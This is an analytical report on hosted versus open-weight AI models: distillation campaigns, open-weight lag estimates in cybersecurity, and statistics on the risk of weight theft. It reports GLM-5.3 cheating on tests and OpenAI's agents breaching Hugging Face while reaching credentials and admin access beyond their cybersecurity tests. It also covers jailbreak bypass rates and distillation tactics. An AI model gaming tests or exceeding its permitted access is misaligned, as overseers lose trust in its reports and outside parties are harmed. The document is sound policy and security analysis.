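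Anthropic's own report on the distillation campaigns shows how difficult they are to stop. The companies reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. But when Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

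The US agencies suggested that hosts subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. The altered answers could damage a student model more than a ban would, because the distiller would not know which ones to throw away. The Next Web objected that honest customers whom the host wrongly suspected would also get worse answers and have no way to find out.

Mistakes would be common unless detection were extremely accurate. Suppose a host has a million accounts, and 1,000 of them belong to distillers. If its detector catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it will flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. More than nine in ten of the customers who receive altered answers will then be honest. Looking for groups of accounts that behave alike, as Anthropic does, should produce fewer false alarms than judging each account separately.

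Restricting a model's release to a few hundred approved organisations is a blunter defence. Distillers outside that group cannot train on the model's outputs, and the host can watch the approved users much more easily than the general public. But the host gives up most of its sales, and distillers can still use any comparable model on general sale.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The open-weight lag reflects every way of catching up, so we can estimate it without settling the argument about distillation. Several people have measured it by comparing test scores.

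Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, because it puts old and new models on a common scale. For each important open-weight model, the lag is the time between the first day a publicly available hosted model had scored at least as high and the day the open-weight model's weights came out.

| Open-weight model | Lag when its weights came out |
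|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

The headline figure of about three months is the 93 days between the release of Claude Fable 5.1 and 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model on that date was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Fable 5.1 was the first hosted model to reach Kimi's score of 337. Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Fable 5.1. The lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a new open-weight model takes the lead, and then it drops.

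Raschka's method can make an open-weight model look more advanced than it is. Suppose the best hosted model scores 300 in January, its successor scores 340 in June, and an open-weight model scores 305 in July. The method gives a lag of one month, because no hosted model had reached 305 before June. Yet the open-weight model is barely better than the January model, and no open-weight model has matched the June one. The length of a hosted model's lead can be measured only once an open-weight model reaches that hosted model's own score. Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November and scored 368, was still well ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December, so its lead was censored at 24 days, meaning that it had lasted at least that long and had not yet ended.

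The figures also give some idea of how much distillation can do in a short time. Moonshot had said it would release Kimi K3's weights at the end of July 2026. If it kept to that date, K3 matched hosted models released in late April. The advisory accuses Moonshot of training K3 on Fable 5, which came out in June. Even if Moonshot did so, K3 did not reach Fable 5's level.

Other overall estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into its own index, found an average lag of three months in October 2025. For January to May 2026, it put the lag at four months.

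Estimates differ on whether the lag has grown or shrunk since early 2025. The web page *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows it peaking at nearly ten months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, then falling to between two and three and a half months by the middle of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), found the smallest gap around January 2025 and a larger one since. The December peak and the January low conflict less than they seem to, because DeepSeek released R1, a much stronger model, only about a month after V3.

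### The lag in cybersecurity

The lag in the skills that matter most for safety can be longer or shorter than an overall score suggests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares hosted and open-weight models on two kinds of hacking test.

The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what compiled code does. Some need little security training, and others need an expert. Each model got five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier.

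In the second kind of test, a model has to carry out a whole attack. One of these tests simulates a company network of about 20 computers, where the attacker has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the result from the first kind of test, because it had fewer simulated networks than individual tasks. A model that stops partway may also have the hacking skill for the next step but have trouble following a long plan.

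AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warned that the result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested GLM-5.2. It concluded that the model probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model when it was released, but was significantly less capable than the best hosted US models.

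Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months came in October. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranked models on a version of Epoch's index that uses only cybersecurity tests. By then the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores:

| Model | Released | Cybersecurity score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (hosted) | March 2026 | 157 |
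| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 (hosted) | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (hosted) | April 2026 | 165 |

GLM-5.3 scored between the hosted models of March and April, which put it six to seven months behind in mid-October. Measured to the end of August, when Z.ai published the weights, the lag would be four to six months, close to AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2. Barry's estimate also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, which may have shortened the lag. Mantell and Stewart add that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

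### Why equal scores can hide a gap

Two models with the same score may differ a good deal in what they can do. The study of 17 benchmarks separated eight private tests, whose questions are unpublished, from nine public ones. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public tests but eight to ten on the private ones. This is probably because developers train their models on the public questions or similar ones, which raises scores more than ability. Companies with hosted models can do this too, so the larger gap on private tests suggests that open-weight developers have gained more from it.

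Cheating inflates some test scores. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that GLM-5.3 had reached some correct answers by cheating (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Irregular also saw it succeed at attacks with several stages, so some of its ability was real. Hosted models sometimes cheat too, so cheating distorts the comparison between open-weight and hosted models only if one side does it more.

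Epoch AI also tested six leading models on 11 tasks like those its own staff do, including graphic design, data analysis and short research reports. The best hosted models did fairly well on tasks with clear instructions, such as coding. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with those. The sample is small, with one attempt at each task, but the gap was visible in work that nobody had turned into a public benchmark.

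The comparison also depends on the index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when the model first appeared, Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points on another of its scales, ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58. On the index that Raschka used, Fable 5.1 scored at least as high as Kimi. Kimi, an open-weight model, therefore appears to have overtaken all but one of the hosted models on the first scale but to be months behind on the second.

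However, open-weight models are more useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from them, and thinks it slightly underestimated what they can do. They are also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the Claude models in the comparison, so an attacker with a fixed budget could afford nearly twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model, cost $1.19 per attempt.

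All these estimates measure the lag from a hosted model's public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If so, outsiders are further behind those models than the published lag implies.

### The case of Mythos Preview

Adding each estimate of the lag to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, gives a range of dates for an open-weight equivalent:

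| Estimate | Lag | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, overall, at the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | 64 days | 10 June 2026 |
| Raschka, overall, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days | 9 July 2026 |
| Epoch AI, overall average, May 2026 | 4 months | 7 August 2026 |
| AISI, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months | 7 August to 7 November 2026 |
| Barry, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | 7 October to 7 November 2026 |
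| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8 to 10 months | 7 December 2026 to 7 February 2027 |

All but the last of these estimates came out after Mythos Preview, so the table can show whether they are consistent with what happened, but not whether they predicted it. Someone who used Epoch AI's three-month figure in April 2026 would have expected an equivalent model in early July.

AISI's results in July 2026 showed that GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model for hacking, was only level with hosted models from before Mythos Preview. They did not support the argument Uren (2026) made on 26 June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that freely available models had already closed the gap.

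A much stronger candidate, GLM-5.3, came in August. Z.ai announced it on the 14th but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model. The release came about 143 days, or 4.7 months, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

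Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview depends on the test. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models with capabilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 56 times, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. If Mythos Preview also had 410 attempts, the success rates were 12.2% and 13.7%. With so few successes, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, described the result more cautiously than Anthropic had.

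On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 was still five points short of Mythos Preview's 165. The best hosted score rose from 157 in March to 171 by October, or about two points a month. If open-weight models improve at the same rate, one should have reached 165 around the middle of November, a little over seven months after Mythos Preview's announcement. This is only a projection, but it agrees with Barry's estimate.

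The best estimate is therefore five to seven months. An open-weight model came very close to matching the hosted model on one important skill, building exploits, in under five months, while a broader set of hacking tests suggests a lag of about seven. Raschka's overall lag would have predicted an equivalent too early. The private tests pointed to December at the earliest, which looks too late for exploits but may still be right for other abilities.

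Z.ai seems to have reached that level without distilling Mythos Preview. The advisory accuses it of distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, both of which it could reach through ordinary accounts or resellers, and CyberScoop and The Next Web mention no campaign against Mythos Preview. Anthropic's restriction may have denied distillers one of the two best teacher models, but they could still use GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month as Mythos Preview and scored only three points lower on Epoch AI's index.

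GLM-5.3's skills extend beyond benchmarks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed in a controlled experiment that the model could work out how to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that its makers had published but not yet sent to users. Fasano and colleagues also used simple techniques to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

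More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, though, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that the AI researcher Nathan Lambert took this as a reason not to ban open-weight models. The absence of known attacks is limited reassurance, because it is still early and attackers have no reason to reveal which model they used. WannaCry came 28 days after the leak of the exploit it used, but that was finished code, whereas someone using a model has to choose a target and get the attack to work.

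People who only have a home computer face a further delay, because GLM-5.3 has hundreds of billions of weights, far too many for such a machine. As of August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for a consumer graphics card were matching the best models within a year. If the same lag held for hacking, someone could run a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview on a gaming computer by about April 2027.

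## What yearly failure rate do these records suggest?

Open-weight models took five to seven months to come close to Claude Mythos Preview. A thief who copied its weights in the first month would have had its abilities much sooner. The likelihood of such a theft depends on the failure rate, the number of failures per year of exposure.

No leading AI developer is known to have lost the weights of a hosted model. That is compatible with a yearly rate of such losses anywhere from almost zero to about 15% per developer, and the rate could be higher if some thefts stay secret.

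### Which cases resemble a hosted model

The kinds of case in this history differ in five ways that affect how fast a restriction fails:

| Kind of case | Who holds the file | Number of holders | Attackers | Moving the file | Would a failure become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, consoles and games | customers | up to millions | hobbyists and pirates | unnecessary, the attacker has it | nearly always |
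| Secret source code | the owner, sometimes partners | one to dozens | intruders and employees, or nobody if the owner slips | easy | only if someone posts it |
| Restricted hacking tools | agencies, contractors, some customers | a few to dozens | insiders, states, criminals | easy, most are small | often years later, or never |
| Past model leaks | NovelAI alone, or approved outsiders | one to many | an intruder, approved recipients | easy | yes, someone posted the weights |
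| Leading hosted models | the developer and its cloud companies | a few | criminals, insiders, states | harder, up to terabytes | uncertain |

Films and consoles are the poorest match for hosted models, because the attacker owns a copy. Secret source code is closer, but few governments would spend millions to steal a video website's code. Gekker and colleagues think a rival state with stolen weights could wipe out years of technological advantage, and they call protection against the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. Thieves of weights therefore probably have motives similar to those of the people who went after the NSA's and Trenchant's hacking tools.

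Weights are harder to move than those tools. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Dean (2025) assumes that a thief needs to get out two terabytes a month for a model and one kilobyte for the research ideas behind it. (Dean calls this a difference of about a million times, but the figures give two billion.) An exploit is also tiny beside a large model, so limits on outgoing data would do little to keep an exploit from leaking.

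Past model leaks offer only a limited comparison because there are very few of them, and none is known to have come from a large developer's own servers.

The best guide is therefore a mixture of leaks of server-only source code, which show how companies lose files through mistakes and ordinary intruders, and leaks of hacking tools, which show what insiders and states can do. Neither group gives a rate, because nobody has counted the organisations that kept such code or tools and never lost them. Consoles have much better dates, so they are useful for showing how the calculation works, even though they are the wrong kind of case.

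All the rates below are for leaks of the file itself. Unauthorised use of a hosted model is far more frequent. For example, outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

### Turning dates into a rate

The basic estimate is

failure rate = number of failures / total years of exposure.

A censored case adds its years to the total but no failure. Suppose one of three secret files leaks after one year, another leaks after three, and the third has not leaked after eight. That makes two failures in twelve years, or one every six years.

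If the rate stays constant, the chance that a restriction survives for a given time is

survival = exp(−rate × years).

The exponential appears because a file stays secret for a year only if it stays secret every day of that year, and the chances for each day multiply. At a failure rate of 0.1 a year, a file has a 61% chance of staying secret for five years.

Michael Steil's list in *Playstation 3 Hacking* gives times to failure for twelve locked devices. The eight that fell fastest lasted about 1.4 years between them. The GameCube and the Xbox 360 add a year each, and so does the iPod if its "under 12 months" counts as a full year. The PlayStation 3 adds four. The total is about 8.4 device-years, so the rate is

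12 / 8.4 ≈ 1.4 failures a year.

Microsoft's Xbox One, which came out after Steil wrote, lasted 12.3 years. Adding it gives

13 / 20.7 ≈ 0.6 failures a year.

The rate is less than half what it would be without one device, because that device accounts for about 60% of all the exposure. An estimate made in 2025, when the Xbox One was still unbroken, would have been about the same.

A constant rate also fits these devices poorly. At 1.4 failures a year, one or two of Steil's twelve devices should have failed within a month, but four did. A device would also have only a 0.3% chance of lasting four years, as the PlayStation 3 did. Even at 0.6 failures a year, a device would have about one chance in 2,300 of lasting as long as the Xbox One.

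The likely reason is that the devices had different failure rates. An average across them is too low for devices with weak protection and too high for those with strong protection. AI companies probably differ just as much, so a rate that pools NovelAI with OpenAI would be inaccurate for both.

### Twenty years without a known theft

The leading AI developers have no recorded failures, so the basic estimate, failures divided by years, gives a yearly rate of zero. Taken literally, that would mean nobody will ever steal a hosted model. Statisticians instead estimate the highest rate at which a record with no failures would still be unsurprising.

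With a rate r and T years of exposure, the chance of seeing no failure is exp(−r × T). This falls to 5% when r × T is about 3, so any rate above

3 / T

would have produced such a clean record less than one time in twenty. This is the rule of three. Medical researchers use a version of it for side effects: if none of 300 patients has a certain reaction, the 95% upper limit on its probability is 3/300, or 1%.

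OpenAI and Anthropic together have about ten developer-years of hosting, and Google and a few others would bring the total to something like 20, depending on whom one counts as leading. Taking 20 as an illustration, the upper bound is

3 / 20 = 0.15 thefts per developer per year.

Five developers have ten developer-years of exposure over the next two years. At the upper bound, the chance of at least one theft is

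1 − exp(−0.15 × 10) ≈ 78%.

Twenty years without a theft don't rule out a failure rate high enough to make a theft in the next two years more likely than not, but they don't show that the rate is that high. A rate of 0.01 fits the record even better and puts the chance of a theft in those two years at about 10%.

Engineers face the same problem with equipment that has never broken down. Atwood (2014), in *Zero failure data*, describes several ways of dealing with it, including one that starts from the Jeffreys prior. This is a standard assumption when there is no other information, and here it has the same effect as counting half a failure. The estimate becomes 0.5/20, or 0.025 a year, and the chance of at least one theft among five developers in two years is about 22%. Atwood classes both this method and the upper bound as pessimistic. That is probably fair for a pump or a valve, because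 similar equipment usually has a long history of working. It is less clear for weights, because thieves may try harder to steal them as they become more valuable.

Atwood also suggests borrowing data from similar equipment, or dividing a system into parts that have failed often enough to measure. For a hosted model, the parts might be getting into the network, reaching the weights, and copying them out before anyone notices. A developer could test each part with its own staff or hired attackers and multiply the results. Outsiders can't make this estimate because developers rarely publish such tests.

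### Counting one failure

With so little data, a single case changes the estimate substantially. One theft in 20 developer-years gives a rate of 0.05 a year, double the figure from the Jeffreys prior, and raises the upper bound from 0.15 to about 0.24.

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks that RAND cited involved shared weights, so they don't belong in a failure rate for hosted weights. Including NovelAI would mean also including every other small company that hosts its own model, and nobody knows how many there are or how many years they have gone without a leak.

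The breach at the hosting company Fireworks AI in October 2026 is harder to classify. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the intruders reached a few customers' unfinished model weights. If that counts as a failure, it could be attributed either to the customers, who owned the models, or to Fireworks, which held the files. None of the customers is known to be a leading developer, so the count remains at 20 clean years for now.

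### Thefts that nobody reports

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends the rule of three only when reviewers also consider how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. Thoroughness matters because a trial can miss headaches if the researchers never ask patients about them.

*Missing data as data* makes a similar point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglary there must be rare. If only 10% answer, the lack of reports is much weaker evidence. A developer that misses or hides a theft is like a resident who doesn't answer.

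The formula can allow for this. If only a share q of thefts becomes public, the clean record limits only the rate of publicly known thefts, and the upper bound on all thefts becomes 3/(q × T). If half of thefts become public, the bound doubles to 0.30 a year. If a tenth do, it rises to 1.5 a year, which is about the rate at which hackers broke Steil's consoles and too high to be a useful limit.

Delayed disclosure also raises the upper bound, even if every theft eventually becomes public. Trenchant took two and a half years to learn that someone was selling its exploits. If a theft of weights took two years to become public, we could not yet know about thefts in the last two years of each developer's record. Five developers with 20 years of records between them would then have only ten usable years, and the upper bound would again be 0.30.

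The table shows how much these assumptions matter. Every row starts from 20 developer-years.

| Assumption | Thefts per developer per year | Chance of at least one among five developers in two years |
|---|---|---|
| No theft, Jeffreys prior | 0.025 | 22% |
| No theft, 95% upper bound | 0.15 | 78% |
| One theft, simple estimate | 0.05 | 39% |
| One theft, 95% upper bound | 0.24 | 91% |
| No known theft, half stay secret, 95% upper bound | 0.30 | 95% |

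A reader can choose 22% if they think states rarely steal weights, or 95% if they think states steal them routinely and secretly. The public record can't settle which view is right. Uncertainty about secrecy matters more than the length of the record, because another 20 years without a known failure would only halve the bounds, and nobody knows whether q is a half or a tenth.

### Many people with access

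Some restrictions depend on a group of people or organisations who each hold a copy or a login. The calculation used above for the researchers who received LLaMA works for any such group. If each of n holders has a probability p of a loss in a year, and their losses are unrelated, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each of 50 holders has a 1% chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% in one year and 92% in five. To bring the one-year figure below 5%, each holder's yearly chance would have to fall to about 0.1%.

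Holders are seldom equally careful. Suppose 49 of the 50 each have a 0.1% chance of a loss and the last has a 20% chance. The chance of at least one loss is then 24%, and dropping the careless holder reduces it to about 5%. For a restricted release, finding the weakest partner can help more than small improvements at all the others.

The same formula applies to employees. Dean assumed that around 1,000 people at a leading US company could work with model weights at the end of 2024. Dean also estimated that 0.5% of employees with access to valuable research secrets were leaking them to a rival country, and expected this to reach 1% in 2026. The 0.5% figure is based roughly on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. If it is also right for people who work with weights, a group of 1,000 would include about five spies, and the chance of having none would be under 1%. With 20 people and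 a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one spy is 18%.

These figures overstate the risk of theft at a company whose staff can run a model but not copy it, but they show why it is so valuable to let fewer people read the file. If 1,000 people could read it, keeping the risk at the same 18% would require vetting them well enough that each had less than a one-in-5,000 chance of being a spy.

### Which cases get into the count

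Steil's list covers devices that hackers talked about, and readers objected to gaps in it. One noted that Sega's Dreamcast was missing. Another replied that it didn't belong because it had no lock to break and copied discs simply worked. Counting the Dreamcast as a lock that failed at once adds a failure but no exposure, which raises the rate from 1.4 to about 1.5. Adding the Xbox One instead lowers it to 0.6. Omitting a long survivor therefore distorts the rate much more than omitting a quick failure.

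The problem is worse for source code. Among four programs that ran only on their owners' servers, Twitch's code leaked publicly after ten years and Yandex's after 25. The code behind Google's search results has no known public leak after 28 years, and neither does Blizzard's *World of Warcraft* server code after 22. Two leaks in 85 combined years give a rate of about 0.024 per year, close to the 0.025 for AI developers under the Jeffreys prior.

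That agreement means very little. Twitch and Yandex are in the sample because they leaked, and the other two because they are famous for not leaking. The rate would be 0.057 if we counted only Twitch and Yandex, and 0.007 if we added to all four another ten companies that had each kept their code for 20 years. A researcher could get a much better figure by choosing a few hundred companies from an old list, without knowing what had happened to them, and then looking for leaks.

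### Failures with a shared cause

All of these formulas treat failures as unrelated, but failures can share a cause. David reports that Uber, Cursor and Notion each traced a security incident to Fireworks. A list of company breaches would show three failures, although all three came through one supplier. At Uber, the attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data without setting off the company's alerts.

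The leading developers also share suppliers. In April 2026 OpenAI found a security issue involving Axios, a widely used programming tool, but saw no sign that anyone had compromised its systems or intellectual property (Abraham, 2026, *OpenAI identifies security issue involving third-party tool*). An attack on TanStack, another shared library, also affected OpenAI, which found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data (Reuters, *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library*). Neither incident is known to have reached any model weights, but many other companies use the same tools.

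As with the games that relied on Denuvo, a record without failures tells us less when one cause could make several developers fail. In the extreme case, one flaw would expose every developer at once. The 20 developer-years would then count as only the six and a half calendar years since OpenAI opened its first API, and the upper bound would rise to 3/6.5, or 0.46 failures a year. The chance of a failure within two years would be up to 60%, and in that failure all five developers would lose their weights together. The real situation must lie somewhere between this case and complete independence.

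### When AI changes the attackers

A past failure rate is a good guide only if attackers and defenders stay roughly as they were. Most of the cases here predate AI agents that can find and exploit flaws by themselves.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were OpenAI's, and they were trying to complete cybersecurity tests. Along the way, they gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In a separate test, another model found a signing key the agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator login.

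OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents had breached Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. The company later acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

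We can learn little from the 20 clean developer-years about the risk from an attacker like this, which starts inside the developer's own network and can work around the clock. But AI also helps defenders. Models can find flaws before attackers do and read far more logs than a security team could. Nobody has shown whether AI does more to help attackers steal weights or defenders protect them.

The survival formula can handle a changing rate by adding up the risk year by year. If the rate stays at 0.025 per developer per year, the chance of at least one theft among five developers in three years is 31%. If it starts there and doubles every year as attackers improve, the chance is 58%. If better defences halve it every year, the chance is 20%. Over three years, the direction of the trend matters about as much as the starting rate, and past cases provide almost no evidence about that direction.

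### A theft before open models catch up

These rates can be used to calculate C in Edward Felten's formula, C/(C + L), which gives the share of secrecy's benefit that a developer keeps. C is the average time between thefts, or one divided by the failure rate, and L is the open-weight lag.

With a six-month lag, the developer keeps about 93% of the benefit at the upper bound of 0.15 thefts a year, where C is 6.7 years, and nearly 99% at 0.025 thefts a year. Even if half of all thefts stay secret, which raises the upper bound to 0.30, the developer keeps 87%.

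These figures look reassuring because the lag is so short that most models become replaceable before anyone is likely to steal them, but they treat each developer separately. If five developers have models of similar ability, a thief can get that ability from any of them. At the upper bound, their combined rate is 0.75 a year, which lowers the share to 73%. If each developer's rate is 0.025 a year, the share is 94%.

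An average also hides the bad cases. A state that steals a model in its first week gets the full benefit of the lead, and that one theft may matter far more than all the thefts that come too late to be useful. If open-weight developers fell further behind, a theft would have more time to do harm. With a lag of two years, the 73% would drop to 40%.

### How forecasts of theft have fared

In May 2022 the forecasting website Metaculus asked whether the weights of OPT-175B, a model that Meta shared with approved researchers, would become public through a leak or hack before 2023. The typical forecast among 57 forecasters was 1%, and the answer was no (Metaculus, *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available*, 2022). But two months after the question closed, somebody leaked LLaMA, which Meta had shared in the same way, so 1% was probably too low for models shared like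 this.

A later question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, came closer to the theft of hosted weights. *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of...* covered whether Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would disclose before 2027 that a cyberattack had probably taken the weights of one of its proprietary models. With about seven months left, the market stood at 41%. Two automated traders that bet against it put the chance at 18% and about 25%. One pointed out that an attack had to succeed and reach weights, not just code or documents, and that the company then had to announce it.

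The market price was hard to reconcile with the record. A 41% chance over seven months for four companies works out to about 0.23 announced thefts per company per year, well above the upper bound of 0.15. At that rate, the chance of 20 developer-years passing without an announcement would have been only 1%. The 18% estimate implies a rate of about 0.085, which fits the record well. None of the four companies had announced a theft by early December 2026. That alone can't show that 41% was wrong, but the lower estimates were better supported.

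A narrower Metaculus question, *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July...*, is about the Hugging Face incident. Fourteen forecasters gave a 7% chance that someone would confirm before 2027 that the agents had taken any OpenAI weights. As with the Manifold market, a theft that stayed secret would count as a no.

In the most detailed prediction, made in April 2025, Dean expected leading US companies to reach a version of RAND's security level 3 during 2026, and China to steal the most advanced US model in early 2027. The first part has held up fairly well, since one informal assessment in 2026 put leading companies at about level 3. The date for the theft has not arrived. Dean also expected the US government to discover the theft within a month. That looks optimistic, since the CIA took ten and a half months to learn of its own loss, though copying terabytes should be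 easier to notice.

Dean also polled security professionals at workshops on AI security and found a strong consensus that a state would steal a leading US model before 2030. The clean record is consistent with their forecast. Five developers accumulate about 23 developer-years between April 2025 and the end of 2029. The chance of at least one theft in that period is 97% at a yearly failure rate of 0.15 per developer, and 44% at a rate of 0.025.

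In these questions, stealing an old, weak model counts the same as stealing the newest one. Metaculus' *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI exceed the indicated...* is instead about how much computing went into the largest stolen model, with thresholds that rise steeply from 2026 to 2036. That is closer to what safety planners need to know, because a thief who took GPT-3's weights today would gain very little.

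## How far should a safety plan rely on hosting?

People who expect hosting to keep a model's hacking skills out of general circulation for about six months still disagree about how far to rely on it. Some think six months of control are clearly worthwhile. Others think hosting mainly protects revenue. Still others would accept it only with far better security, or only as one stage of a gradual release. The value of those six months depends largely on what defenders can do in that time. The best evidence so far comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview.

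### Keeping the power of recall

The basic case for hosting is that a developer may discover after release that its model is more dangerous than it thought, and can act on the discovery only if it still controls the weights. On this view, hosting is worthwhile even if it is leaky and temporary. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions hundreds of universal jailbreaks that the non-profit Far.ai found in two hosted models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because the models are hosted, both companies can still repair them.

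Some supporters of open models also welcome a delay. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls a lag of 6 to 18 months "a total blessing" because it leaves time to watch what the strongest models can do while open ones continue to thrive. The lag in hacking skills is now at the bottom of that range.

The best reply is that being able to recall a model matters little if its release would have done little harm. Lambert argued in the autumn that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more attacks but no sudden jump in danger. Lambert's evidence was the lack of known attacks involving GLM-5.3.

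That evidence is weaker than it looks, because GLM-5.3 arrived almost five months after Mythos Preview, which gave defenders time to prepare. Late October also brought so many disclosures of critical flaws, including some in the programming language PHP and the software platform GitLab, that people called it "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the original argument but admits to being nervous about it and doubts that "fine" is the right word for a costly period of repairs.

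### Is limited release just a business model?

On 21 April, Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, responded on X to the news that outsiders had been using Mythos Preview. Delangue (2026) wrote that APIs and limited releases are "not a safety policy, they’re a business model". He did not mind the business model if companies were open about it, but thought that it gave "a false impression of control and safety", especially in cybersecurity.

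Others also suspected commercial motives. Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts saw limited releases as marketing, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* called the programme "a fantastic PR move". But a measure can both make money and prevent harm, so we can't judge from the motive whether hosting delays misuse. Delangue has a commercial interest too, since Hugging Face depends on people sharing models. Anthropic also gave up sales by limiting Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, although the publicity may have made up for some of the loss.

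A more serious objection is that hosting may create false confidence. If hospitals and software companies believe that dangerous models are locked away, they may put off security work. The Mythos breach showed that the restrictions were weaker than advertised, but nobody appears to have measured whether they led anyone to delay that work. The little available evidence suggests the opposite. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many fixes as usual, and that Microsoft expected its own batches of fixes to keep growing. But these are large, well-informed companies, and a small hospital may have reacted differently.

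Delangue also thinks that open models help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in its defence. Delangue argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, called this overstated, according to The Next Web. A defence protects only the people who install it, so an attacker can look for somebody who hasn't.

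A host can also give defenders access without publishing the weights, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. Open weights have a clear advantage only for defenders whom the host turns away, or who can't send confidential data to another company during an attack. That could be a large group, because most organisations were not Glasswing partners.

### Hosting only with much stronger security

Some security specialists worry less about releases than about theft. If states will try to steal the most capable models, and present defences can't stop them, a plan that relies on hosting is unsound until the defences improve. RAND describes the defences needed in its highest security level, which Gekker and colleagues doubt any company could reach without government help.

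A better objection to tighter security than its cost is that an open-weight equivalent will soon end the developer's exclusive control anyway. By Felten's formula, if open-weight models lag by six months, cutting thefts from 0.15 to 0.025 a year raises the share of secrecy's benefit that a developer keeps by only about six percentage points. If they lag by two years, the same cut raises the share from 77% to 95%.

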